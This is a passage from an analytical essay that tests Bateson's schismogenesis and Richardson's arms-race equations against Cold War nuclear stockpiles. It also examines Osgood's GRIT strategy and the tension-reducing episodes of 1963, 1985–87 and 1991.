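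Bateson's theory can become testable if the person using it commits to a description in advance. They would have to classify a relationship by how the two sides behave in other matters, such as how they respond to each other's successes in sport or science, and only then predict how each will react when the other's arsenal grows or shrinks. They would also have to name the restraining factors before knowing whether the race stopped. A prediction that a rival will relax when its opponent falls behind could then turn out false.

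## Whether the American and Soviet build-up fitted the theory, 1945–1991

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons against each other for more than forty years, and historians know roughly how many each side had in each year. Few rivalries offer a better test of Bateson's theory. The period after 1967 is hard for the theory to explain, because the American stockpile started to shrink while the Soviet one kept growing for almost two decades.

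### The two stockpiles

The American figures below from 1965 onwards are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The earlier American figures and all the Soviet ones are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who compiled such counts for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reproduces their table.

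| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 |

The Soviet column is less reliable than the American one. The peak of 45,000 comes from a statement by Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that studied nuclear arsenals, thought that only about 33,000 of these weapons may have been in service, because the Soviet Union seems to have kept most of its outdated warheads while the United States dismantled its own and reused the material. The American figures leave out retired warheads. If the same share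 of the Soviet stockpile was out of use in earlier years, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in about 1981 instead of 1978, but the American stockpile still shrank while the Soviet one grew.

### What the theories expected

In 1980 the United States had slightly fewer warheads than in 1962 (24,104 against 25,540), while the Soviet Union had about nine times as many (30,062 against 3,322). Richardson's equation therefore predicts that the United States would be building faster in 1980 than in 1962, because it had far more Soviet warheads to respond to and a slightly lighter burden. This holds for any positive values of the response and the burden. The American stockpile actually grew by 2,593 in the year after 1962 and shrank by 896 in the year after 1980. The equation could still hold if American grievances had faded, but Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979.

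Bateson's own formula for rivalry fits better for a while. It predicts that the leader's stockpile will shrink and the follower's will grow until they are equal, which happened between 1967 and 1978. But the follower should also slow down as the gap closes, and the Soviet Union sped up. It added about 1,100 warheads a year from 1967 to 1970, when it was roughly 19,000 behind on average, and about 2,100 a year from 1975 to 1978, when it was less than 4,000 behind. Under the formula, it should have stopped once it drew level, but it added almost 20,000 more by 1986, while the United States cut another 1,100.

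In his wartime essay on morale, Bateson made the looser prediction that a symmetrical rival tries harder when the other side looks strong and relaxes when the other side looks weak. The United States did nearly the reverse. Its stockpile grew fastest between 1958 and 1961, when it already had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It added about 14,300 in that period, while the Soviet Union added 1,600. It then cut back as the Soviet Union caught up. Calling the relationship complementary instead would mean choosing the label after seeing the numbers, and it would fit poorly with Bateson's view that Americans are among the peoples who learn not to bully.

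### Does quality rescue the prediction?

A count of warheads may not capture the arms race, because warheads differ so much. In the 1970s both powers deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The number of American warheads on long-range weapons therefore rose even as the total fell. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, the drop came among short-range weapons, and quality improved throughout the stockpile. The combined explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960, at about ten times its level in the mid-1990s. It fell because more accurate weapons need smaller explosions.

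The American arsenal was past its peak by 1961 in explosive power and by 1968 in total warheads, but its number of long-range warheads was still rising in the 1970s. The United States can therefore appear to have been racing or disarming in the same decade, depending on the measure.

There is a decent argument for counting only the long-range weapons, because each country used them to threaten the other's cities, whereas the nuclear artillery shells and land mines were largely meant for Soviet armies in Europe. In a survey of documents from the middle of the Cold War, the National Security Archive (2021) reports that neither power wanted to be in an "inferior" position and that both looked for an advantage. Through the 1970s the Americans roughly doubled their long-range warheads, and the Soviet total grew faster from a lower base. Counting this way removes the contradiction with Bateson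 and Richardson, but a game theorist would also expect both arsenals to grow. It also requires a judgement about which weapons the rivals treated as a challenge, much as anyone studying an exchange of gifts has to know whose triumph each gift was.

### McNamara's action and reaction

The best-known statement that the two powers were driving each other's build-up came from Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, reproduces the main passage. McNamara said that actions on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the intentions behind them, and that even "realistically potential actions" could do so. He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said it fuels an arms race. He did not mention Bateson, but his idea is close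 to Bateson's, in which each side reacts to the other's reactions.

The so-called missile gap was his clearest case. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. Soon after becoming Kennedy's defence secretary, McNamara told reporters that there was no gap. In a public television interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun. He thought the Air Force had misread scarce information in good faith. The Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles at the time. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and in 1967 McNamara conceded that better information would have led it to build a smaller force.

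McNamara himself had favoured a large margin. In a recorded conversation of December 1962 he advised Kennedy to take whatever number of weapons seemed necessary, "double it and buy it". By 1967 he was defending the resulting arsenal by arguing that planners must assume the worst plausible case. According to the abridged text of his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these, if delivered, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

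A force of this kind does not need to grow whenever the rival's does. Its size depends on how many cities it has to threaten, so extra Soviet missiles matter only if they could destroy the American ones before launch. A defence that shoots down incoming warheads also matters, because it reduces the number that arrive. With McNamara's figures, and assuming that all the alert weapons survived a first attack, a Soviet defence would have had to stop more than four out of five warheads to bring the number arriving below 400. Few engineers thought that possible, but a cautious planner on either side would still have added weapons.

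McNamara therefore regarded missile defence as the most likely cause of a new round. The Soviet Union was already deploying one system. According to University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967*, he told Americans that they had no reason for alarm, and warned that a heavy American system would give the Soviets a strong motive to increase their offensive forces until they cancelled it out. Yet the Pentagon had already begun to prepare for a large Soviet defence that did not exist, chiefly by speeding up work on MIRVs. Some of its planners worried that the Soviet Union would copy recent American advances, so the Americans were reacting to a Soviet response to their own work before that response had happened.

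In 1935 Bateson hoped that policy-makers might become aware of schismogenesis and co-operate to deal with it. McNamara came about as close to that awareness as any official could. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why missile defences were destabilising, and spoke of the "insane road" that both countries were following. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. Three months later, in the speech that explained the action-reaction phenomenon, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. He joined in the process despite understanding it, largely for domestic reasons.

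### Wohlstetter's reply

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, attacked McNamara's account in two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*. According to Arms Control Wonk, he called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". Nobody would deny the idea if it means only that rivals take notice of each other. Wohlstetter checked the stronger claim that American overestimates drove both sides to build more weapons.

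He compared the forecasts of Soviet long-range missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had published in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In the great majority of some fifty forecasts, the Soviet Union built more than the highest number predicted. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than half since the late 1950s. The United States was therefore not in the spiral that McNamara described, since it had repeatedly underestimated its rival while cutting its own spending.

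McNamara and Wohlstetter could both be right, because the missile gap and Wohlstetter's forecasts come from different years. American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet missiles before 1961 and underestimated it afterwards. McNamara was among those who underestimated it. In 1965 he told a magazine that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were no longer trying to compete in it. In Bateson's terms, he thought they had accepted the submissive role in a complementary relationship, but within a few years their missile-building proved him wrong.

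Wohlstetter's figures mainly concern the American half of the loop, so the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s may still have been a delayed response to the American one of the early 1960s and to the humiliation of withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. After the crisis a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. But a delayed Soviet response would be schismogenesis only if the United States then sped up its own build-up in turn.

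Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms-control negotiator, answered Wohlstetter in an article that the magazine titled "Apes on a Treadmill". He feared that new weapons bought as bargaining chips would bring only a comparable Soviet response. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who also supported arms control, observed that the Soviets built up when the Americans built up and also when they slowed down. The stockpile figures mostly support Brown. In Richardson's terms, Soviet arming depended less on American arms than on the Soviet Union's own ambitions and grievances. Krepon points out that even Wohlstetter accepted that the two countries were rivals. His real complaint, according to Krepon, was that the United States was not competing hard enough.

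### What the regressions found

Political scientists and economists tried to settle the question with annual military budgets. The usual method is to estimate Richardson's constants by measuring how much a country's spending tends to change when its rival spent more the year before, after allowing for the country's own previous spending. If the rival's spending makes no detectable difference, any response was too weak for the method to detect.

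Military budgets can rise together even when neither government is responding to the other. If Congress added 3 per cent to the American budget every year out of habit and Soviet planners added 4 per cent to theirs, a graph of one budget against the other would show an almost straight line. A test named after the economist Clive Granger checks whether the rival's past spending improves a forecast made from the country's own past spending alone, which it would not do in this example.

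In "Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models" (1977), Charles Ostrom compared a Richardson-type arms-race model of American defence budgets with a model of the budget process, in which the armed services ask for somewhat more than last year and the president and Congress trim the request. Neither model was clearly better. In "Arms Race Modeling" (1981), Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied Granger-type tests to pairs of rivals and found that in most pairs, one side's past spending did not help to predict the other's. In the same year, Thomas Cusack and Michael Don Ward studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and also found little support for the arms-race model and somewhat more for domestic causes.

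These results count against a simple loop, but less heavily than they seem to. The published Soviet defence budget was not credible, so researchers relied on American estimates. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet forces cost in roubles, although it had not found that the forces were any larger. Errors that large can hide a real response. Governments also try to anticipate each other. If each correctly guesses the other's budget and adjusts in the same year, one side's spending last year will not help predict the other's spending this year, even though the two are responding closely. It is also hard to detect a response from only twenty or thirty annual figures, especially when its strength may have changed over the period.

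Paul Dunne and Ron Smith reviewed this work in "The Econometrics of Military Arms Races" (2007) and found that the estimates depended a good deal on the countries, the years and the form of the equation. Bateson's theory would predict some of this, since he thought that rivalry changes the people engaged in it. Any method that assumes a constant response would fail if the response grew during the race. But the estimates would also be unstable if there were no relationship at all, so their instability is not evidence for his theory.

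### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are a partial exception, as Smith observed. Jülide Yildirim and Nadir Öcal (2006) found that each country's spending from 1949 to 2003 helped to predict the other's. Conditions were unusually favourable for finding such a link, because the two are neighbours who have fought several wars, their budgets are more open than the Soviet Union's was, and Pakistan has no other rival of comparable importance.

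The warhead counts of India and Pakistan have stayed closer to each other than those of the superpowers. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the website Atomic Archive, lists 38 warheads for India and 44 for Pakistan in 2005, and 110 and 125 in 2015. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that India had 190 and Pakistan 170 by the beginning of 2026. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) describes the two countries as being in an arms race to deploy new types of weapon.

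The Indian and Pakistani arsenals each grew steadily rather than exponentially, by about seven or eight warheads a year between 2005 and 2020, and Pakistan's has grown more slowly since then. Rivals who each wanted a fixed lead would produce this pattern, but so would two countries whose reactors and enrichment plants can make only a limited amount of bomb material a year. Outsiders base their warhead estimates partly on that material, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right. India also has to consider China, which has about 620 warheads, and China in turn watches the United States.

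### Pressure at home

If the budgets responded only weakly to each other, something inside each country must have kept them high. In the 1967 speech where he described action and reaction, McNamara also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons. Once a weapon works well, he said, pressure comes from many directions to buy more of it than prudence requires.

According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, rivalry among the armed services greatly stimulated the growth of the American stockpile. The Army wanted its share of a weapon that had made the Air Force important, and acquired nuclear artillery, air-defence missiles and land mines. The Navy acquired nuclear weapons for use against submarines and aircraft. The United States put 65 types of warhead into service, far more than it needed to match the Soviet Union, which had few of its own during much of this expansion.

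Bateson insisted that schismogenesis occurs between groups within a society as well as between societies, so he could have cited the US Army, Navy and Air Force as an example. Each responded to the others' nuclear weapons by acquiring its own, while all three competed for money from Congress. This might explain why the American stockpile grew fastest when the Soviet one was tiny, because American generals were partly competing with the other services. The theory would gain support if the records showed that each service's requests rose in response to another's. But they might show only that all three wanted more money anyway.

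Elections also mattered. Politicians campaigned on the missile gap before it was recognised as an intelligence failure, and by 1967 President Johnson had reason to fear that Republicans would accuse him of leaving a similar gap in missile defence. Many in Congress wanted a defence, and the U.S. State Department's documentary history of the period shows that a partial one would cause trouble because people in unprotected cities would demand the same protection. McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, but that he still thought building one was wrong. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, later attributed the decision to build a limited system chiefly to these bureaucratic and political pressures. Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack found in 1979 that American military spending tended to rise as presidential elections approached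 and to fall after them.

Contractors also had an obvious interest in the build-up, and their factories gave congressmen one. A writer in The New York Review of Books recalled an earlier warning against the "military-industrial complex" and complained that McNamara, after seven years of struggling with the military bureaucracy, never discussed militarism as a social phenomenon.

Domestic explanations also depend on the rivalry. The Air Force could hardly have sold Congress a thousand Minuteman missiles without a Soviet Union to aim them at, and candidates could not have frightened voters with a gap without a rival to fall behind. Domestic interests probably amplified any sign of Soviet building and paid less attention to signs of restraint, which would make a country quick to match increases and slow to match reductions. However, this does not explain why the American stockpile fell by a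 fifth between 1967 and 1978, with the same services, contractors and elections in place. The cost of the war in Vietnam and the retirement of obsolete air-defence weapons are more likely reasons, and neither has much to do with the Soviet stockpile.

McNamara's career bears on Bateson's claim that a contest changes what the contestants want. In 1962 he wanted twice what any reasonable person would ask for, and five years later he called the arms race insane. If competition had simply trained him to value being ahead, his support for the race should have grown. But one official proves little, and McNamara left the Pentagon early in 1968. An institution may still become more competitive if the officials who have doubts are the ones who leave.

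### Do arms races end in war?

Bateson expected an unchecked rivalry to end in breakdown or a new equilibrium, and in 1935 he clearly had war in mind. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, examined the record in "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results" (1958). He listed thirteen races since 1840, beginning with the navies of Britain and France and ending with the nuclear contest then under way. Of the twelve that were over, five ran into war between the rivals:

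- France and Germany on land, 1911–1914
- France and Germany on land, 1934–1939
- Britain and Germany in the air, 1934–1939
- Germany and the Soviet Union on land, 1934–1941
- The United States and Japan at sea, 1934–1941

These five races had lasted three to seven years, while the other seven had lasted six to twenty-six. Huntington concluded that the danger is greatest near the beginning, when the state that used to be ahead may prefer to fight before it loses its advantage, and that a long race tends to settle into a pattern both sides can live with. This contradicts the stages Bateson described in *Naven*, in which the parties dislike each other more the longer the process runs.

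Part of the difference in length arises because war cuts short races that might have gone on for decades. The result also depends on how races are classified. Huntington dated the end of the naval race between Britain and Germany to 1912, when Germany in effect stopped trying to keep up, but the two countries were at war two years later. Counting that race as ending in war raises the total to six out of twelve and adds a sixteen-year race to that group. Four of the original five ended in the Second World War, so they are hardly separate tests.

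Huntington also argued that arms races in quality are safer than races in quantity. A race in numbers takes a growing share of a nation's resources, straining its people, while a new type of weapon gives both sides a fresh start. The nuclear contest after 1967 fits this argument fairly well. The American total stopped rising while the weapons continued to improve, and the two sides did not go to war.

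Later researchers counted many more cases. In "Arms Races and Escalation" (1979), Michael Wallace took 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and asked whether both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. But Wallace counted the world wars as many separate disputes, one for each pair of enemies, so a few alliances supplied much of the evidence. Paul Diehl (1983) corrected for this and measured arming differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that more than three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them.

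Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in 1997 and found that disputes are indeed more likely to become wars when both sides are building up arms. Her later work suggests that this was true before the Second World War but not after it, plausibly because of nuclear weapons. None of these studies shows that the arming caused the wars. As the Yale scholars of 1946 pointed out, governments that expect to fight will arm first. The sample also leaves out any race that never produced a serious dispute.

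The Soviet-American race therefore belongs to the period in which the link between arming and war is weakest, and its peaceful end is weak evidence of what would have happened with conventional weapons. Bateson's alternative outcome, a new equilibrium, might describe the American stockpile, which stayed between about 22,000 and 28,000 warheads from 1970 to 1989. The Soviet stockpile began to fall after 1986, as the two governments turned to treaties and unilateral cuts, and the Soviet Union still had some 35,000 warheads when it dissolved in 1991. Military spending had burdened its economy much more than the American one, although central planning had also failed in many other ways. In Richardson's equations such a burden only slows a country's arming, and Bateson never specified whether the collapse of one exhausted rival would count as the breakdown he predicted.

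## How rivals have reversed an escalation, 1962–1991

The two superpowers began to cut their arsenals together only in the late 1980s, but a plan for starting such a process had existed since 1962. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a series of small concessions without first negotiating for anything in return. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. He reasoned that rivals who match each other's weapons may also match each other's restraint.

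### Osgood's rules

The initiator announces each step before taking it and explains that it is part of a general policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may mistake a withdrawal for a budget cut or a trap.

The initiator then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and keeps taking steps for some time even without a reply. An offer that depends on the rival's consent is poor evidence of good intentions, because the initiator gives up nothing if the rival refuses. Osgood also wanted steps that the rival could check for itself.

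Throughout, the initiator keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to punish an attack. If the rival exploits a concession, the initiator resists, but only enough to restore the previous position. This rule deals with the danger Bateson described in 1971, that a rival may treat restraint as weakness and go on to conquest.

With each announcement, the initiator invites its rival to take a matching step in whatever form suits the rival. The initiator takes different kinds of steps so that no single one weakens it much, and makes them larger only if the rival responds.

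The plan relies on the same mechanism as symmetrical schismogenesis. In the earlier warship example, each country answers the other's change with one half as large, so if one country scraps 80 ships instead of adding them, the two fleets eventually shrink by a total of 160.

Richardson's equations show when a single cut could be enough to reverse an arms race. The two contented states described earlier, with responses of 0.3, burdens of 0.2 and grievances of −1, race if they have 12 units of arms each. If one of them cuts to 7, the total falls from 24 to 19, just below the balance of 20. The first state rearms for a while, to about 9, but the other reduces its arms to a similar level, and after about thirty years neither has any. If the first state cuts only to 9, the total is 21 and the race resumes. Richardson had found that even complete disarmament fails while real grievances remain,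 so Osgood's plan had to reduce tension as well as weapons.

### Tests in the laboratory

The usual prisoner's dilemma experiment allows only complete cooperation or complete defection, so a player cannot take a small step. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues used an extended version with some features of an arms race. In 1968 Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used a similar game to test Osgood's proposal. Some students played each other, and others played a programme that either matched their last move or went slightly further towards disarmament. Students cooperated more with both programmes than with each other, but going further had little advantage over matching.

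Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University and his colleagues found a clearer advantage. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 individuals and 32 groups play thirty rounds against one of four programmes:

- The GRIT programme stated its general intention, announced its choices honestly and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it.
- A competitive programme used its announcements to deceive.
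- A tit-for-tat programme copied the player's previous choice and said nothing.
- A control programme cooperated half the time.

GRIT produced the most cooperation, from both groups and individuals. The difference disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four programmes cooperated every time without announcing it. Announcements may therefore speed up cooperation that steady good behaviour would eventually produce anyway. The experiment does not show whether the statement, the honesty or the retaliation mattered most, since only one programme combined them.

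Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, tested the wording separately. Their 48 subjects played thirty rounds against a simulated partner who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After the tenth round, some subjects received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note promising cooperation outright, because that was how both players could earn the most points. The rest received nothing. Both notes raised cooperation, but the unconditional promise raised it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner was easiest to exploit. In a related experiment, GRIT also raised cooperation when the subject chose second and could exploit the partner without risk.

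In one experiment, retaliation worked best when it was proportionate. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, let sixty women impose a ten-point penalty on an opponent, who retaliated with a penalty of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points and then began to make honest promises. At first, women penalized ten points cooperated more than those penalized five or twenty.

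Osgood's plan is meant to correct a weakness in tit for tat. Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes point out in *Influence Strategies* that one defection can lock two strict reciprocators into retaliating against each other until one of them makes the first concession. They add that when a conflict has escalated badly, such a concession often works better than negotiation, because each side distrusts the other's words. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory and international studies and found that both kinds generally favoured reciprocity with an occasional unilateral step to break a deadlock.

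In these experiments the programmed opponent really was sincere and the subjects risked only points, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Pruitt and his co-authors also report that reciprocity fails with competitive players, who want to beat their partner and have little interest in mutual gain. If Bateson was right that a long rivalry makes people competitive, a plan like Osgood's would work worst in the longest races.

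### Kennedy's speech, June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked an audience at American University in Washington to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said both countries were caught in a cycle in which "new weapons beget counterweapons". He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon discuss a test ban in Moscow.

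Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and the government eased its jamming of Western broadcasts. The next day, it dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. The United States in turn stopped opposing full status for the Hungarian delegation at the United Nations, which it had disputed since Soviet troops crushed the 1956 uprising. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hot line". On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators in Moscow finished in ten days, and the three countries signed the partial test ban on 5 August. That autumn, Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both powers supported a resolution against putting nuclear weapons into orbit.

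The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that they broadly supported a theory like Osgood's, because each gesture drew a reply and tension fell. Etzioni was not neutral, since he had recommended a similar strategy, gradualism, before the speech, but he recognised that most of the steps were symbolic and that one episode could not prove the theory.

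Critics can point to other causes from the same period. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that July for unsuccessful talks. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the test-ban negotiators before Kennedy spoke, so the speech did not start the process. The United States also gave up little by pausing its atmospheric tests, because it had finished a large series the previous November.

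Kennedy's pledge also departed from Osgood's rules by applying only while others refrained. It was closer to an idea of Schelling's, quoted in Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, in which a government makes its proposal by acting on it and continues only while the other side does the same.

The thaw changed relations between the two countries much more than it changed their stockpiles, which both kept growing for years. To win his generals' support for the treaty, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

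### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August that year and invited the United States to do the same. He renewed the moratorium several times, and it lasted nineteen months. According to Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, the United States carried out more than twenty tests in that period. Gorbachev had followed the rules fairly closely, since he announced the step, carried it out without a reply, continued it and asked for a matching one.

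President Reagan's officials had several reasons for distrust. They remembered that Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. Some thought the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". The United States was in the middle of developing new weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some also suspected an attempt to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. This suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

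The announcement made matters worse. Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan on 28 July 1985 and went public the next day, which looked like propaganda to Washington. Between the letter and the broadcast, American officials hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction. Bateson had treated an offer of peace as a message about a contest, but each side read the other's offer as a move in the contest, so the offers became a small symmetrical rivalry of their own.

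Game theorists distinguish cheap talk from a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would be reluctant to imitate. Suppose American officials saw a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was hostile. If a hostile state would declare a test moratorium 80 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 90 per cent of the time, then by Bayes's rule a moratorium would lower their estimate only to 47 per cent. If a hostile state would withdraw a large army 10 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 60 per cent of the time, a withdrawal would lower it to 14 per cent. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men, which was much harder to dismiss than a test moratorium.

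The moratorium may still have had delayed effects. American and Soviet experts on testing held six meetings between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions. Two older treaties limiting the size of tests came into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western suspicion and improved the Soviet image among the American public. This effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else he did in those years.

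### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its ships. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced that he would eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, take 503 long-range missiles off alert and stop testing for a year. Bush made further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, replied the next day.

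Bush handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether this courtesy, the size of the cuts or the good relations between the two leaders made the difference. The two governments had cooperated against Iraq the year before and signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a rival to read such a signal correctly. This is a serious problem for GRIT, which Osgood designed for rivals who did not trust each other.

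Bush's motives also fit the plan poorly. In August a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and the Americans worried about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Bush cared more about getting scattered weapons into safe storage than about reducing tension, and he was ready to act even without a Soviet reply. He also wanted to save money, and the American military had lost interest in some of the weapons he gave up.

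### Treaties and inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on a way to verify the 1991 cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had kept some of the weapons it had promised to destroy. When George W. Bush proposed in 2000 to cut long-range weapons without formal negotiations, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2000) cited Russia's conduct under the earlier initiatives in questioning whether unilateral action would be enough.

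Inspection can strengthen the case for restraint in both versions of the arms game. In the stag hunt, a state that refrains while its rival arms loses 3. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding secret weapons in time for the first state to arm as well, which would cut its loss to 1, its average loss from being cheated falls to 1.4. Refraining is then the better choice if the state thinks the chance of cheating is below about 71 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without inspectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 2 if nobody notices and loses 1 if the rival notices and arms. With the same inspectors, cheating has an average payoff of −0.4, so a state does better to refrain. This holds only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

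For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspectors. As Heinrich explains, the Soviet government thought inspectors would be spies, and the Americans thought a treaty without strict checks would invite cheating. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions largely because they were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors on the ground.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited things that satellites could see, so each side could check the other's compliance. It allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, reduced to one site in 1974, and barred both from interfering with the other's satellites. Limiting defences weakened the incentive to build more missiles to overwhelm them, which McNamara had worried about in 1967. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where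 the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. Heinrich notes that treaties have sometimes similarly legalised a build-up by leaving out a technology.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and stayed for years outside a missile factory in each country. Because each side both inspected and hosted inspectors, the relationship was reciprocal in Bateson's sense, unlike the American plan of 1946, which would have begun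 one-sidedly.

Supporters of firmness credit the agreement to the missiles that the United States began to deploy in western Europe in 1983. But Soviet negotiators responded to the deployment by walking out, and agreement came only after Gorbachev took power. The sequence fits both the view that pressure worked slowly and the view that a new leader was necessary.

President Nixon unilaterally renounced germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union then dropped its objection to banning them separately from chemical weapons, and the two countries signed a convention banning them in 1972. The convention had no inspectors to check compliance. The United States destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

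### Bateson's restraints

Most of the restraints that Bateson suggested in 1935 appear somewhere in these episodes:

| Restraint | 1963 | 1985–1987 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some complementary behaviour | American wheat for a Soviet shortage, but only in the autumn | Little sign of it | The Soviet Union needed Western help |
| Mutual dependence | Both needed the other to avoid a nuclear war | The same | Both needed the Soviet warheads kept safe |
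| Reciprocal dealings | Small concessions in turn | Invitations that the other side turned down | Long lists of cuts in turn |
| A shared outside concern | Radioactive fallout | Nothing new | Iraq, and warheads that might go astray |
| Awareness of the process | Kennedy described the cycle | Gorbachev spoke of breaking a "vicious circle" | Little sign of it |

The table gives some support to Bateson's opinion that a shared outside concern reliably restrains rivals, since there was no new one when the moratorium failed. It does not support his hope that awareness might help, unless both governments have it and trust each other. But a historian who knows the outcome can find an outside concern in almost any year, and three episodes are too few to separate the effects of different restraints.

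Bateson expected a government to respond to its rival, but these governments also responded to how much of their own weapons plans they would have to abandon. Bidgood and Revill suggest, as a hypothesis from a few cases, that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed when weapons programmes on both sides have levelled off. In 1985 a pause would have interrupted American work, but by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished their programmes.

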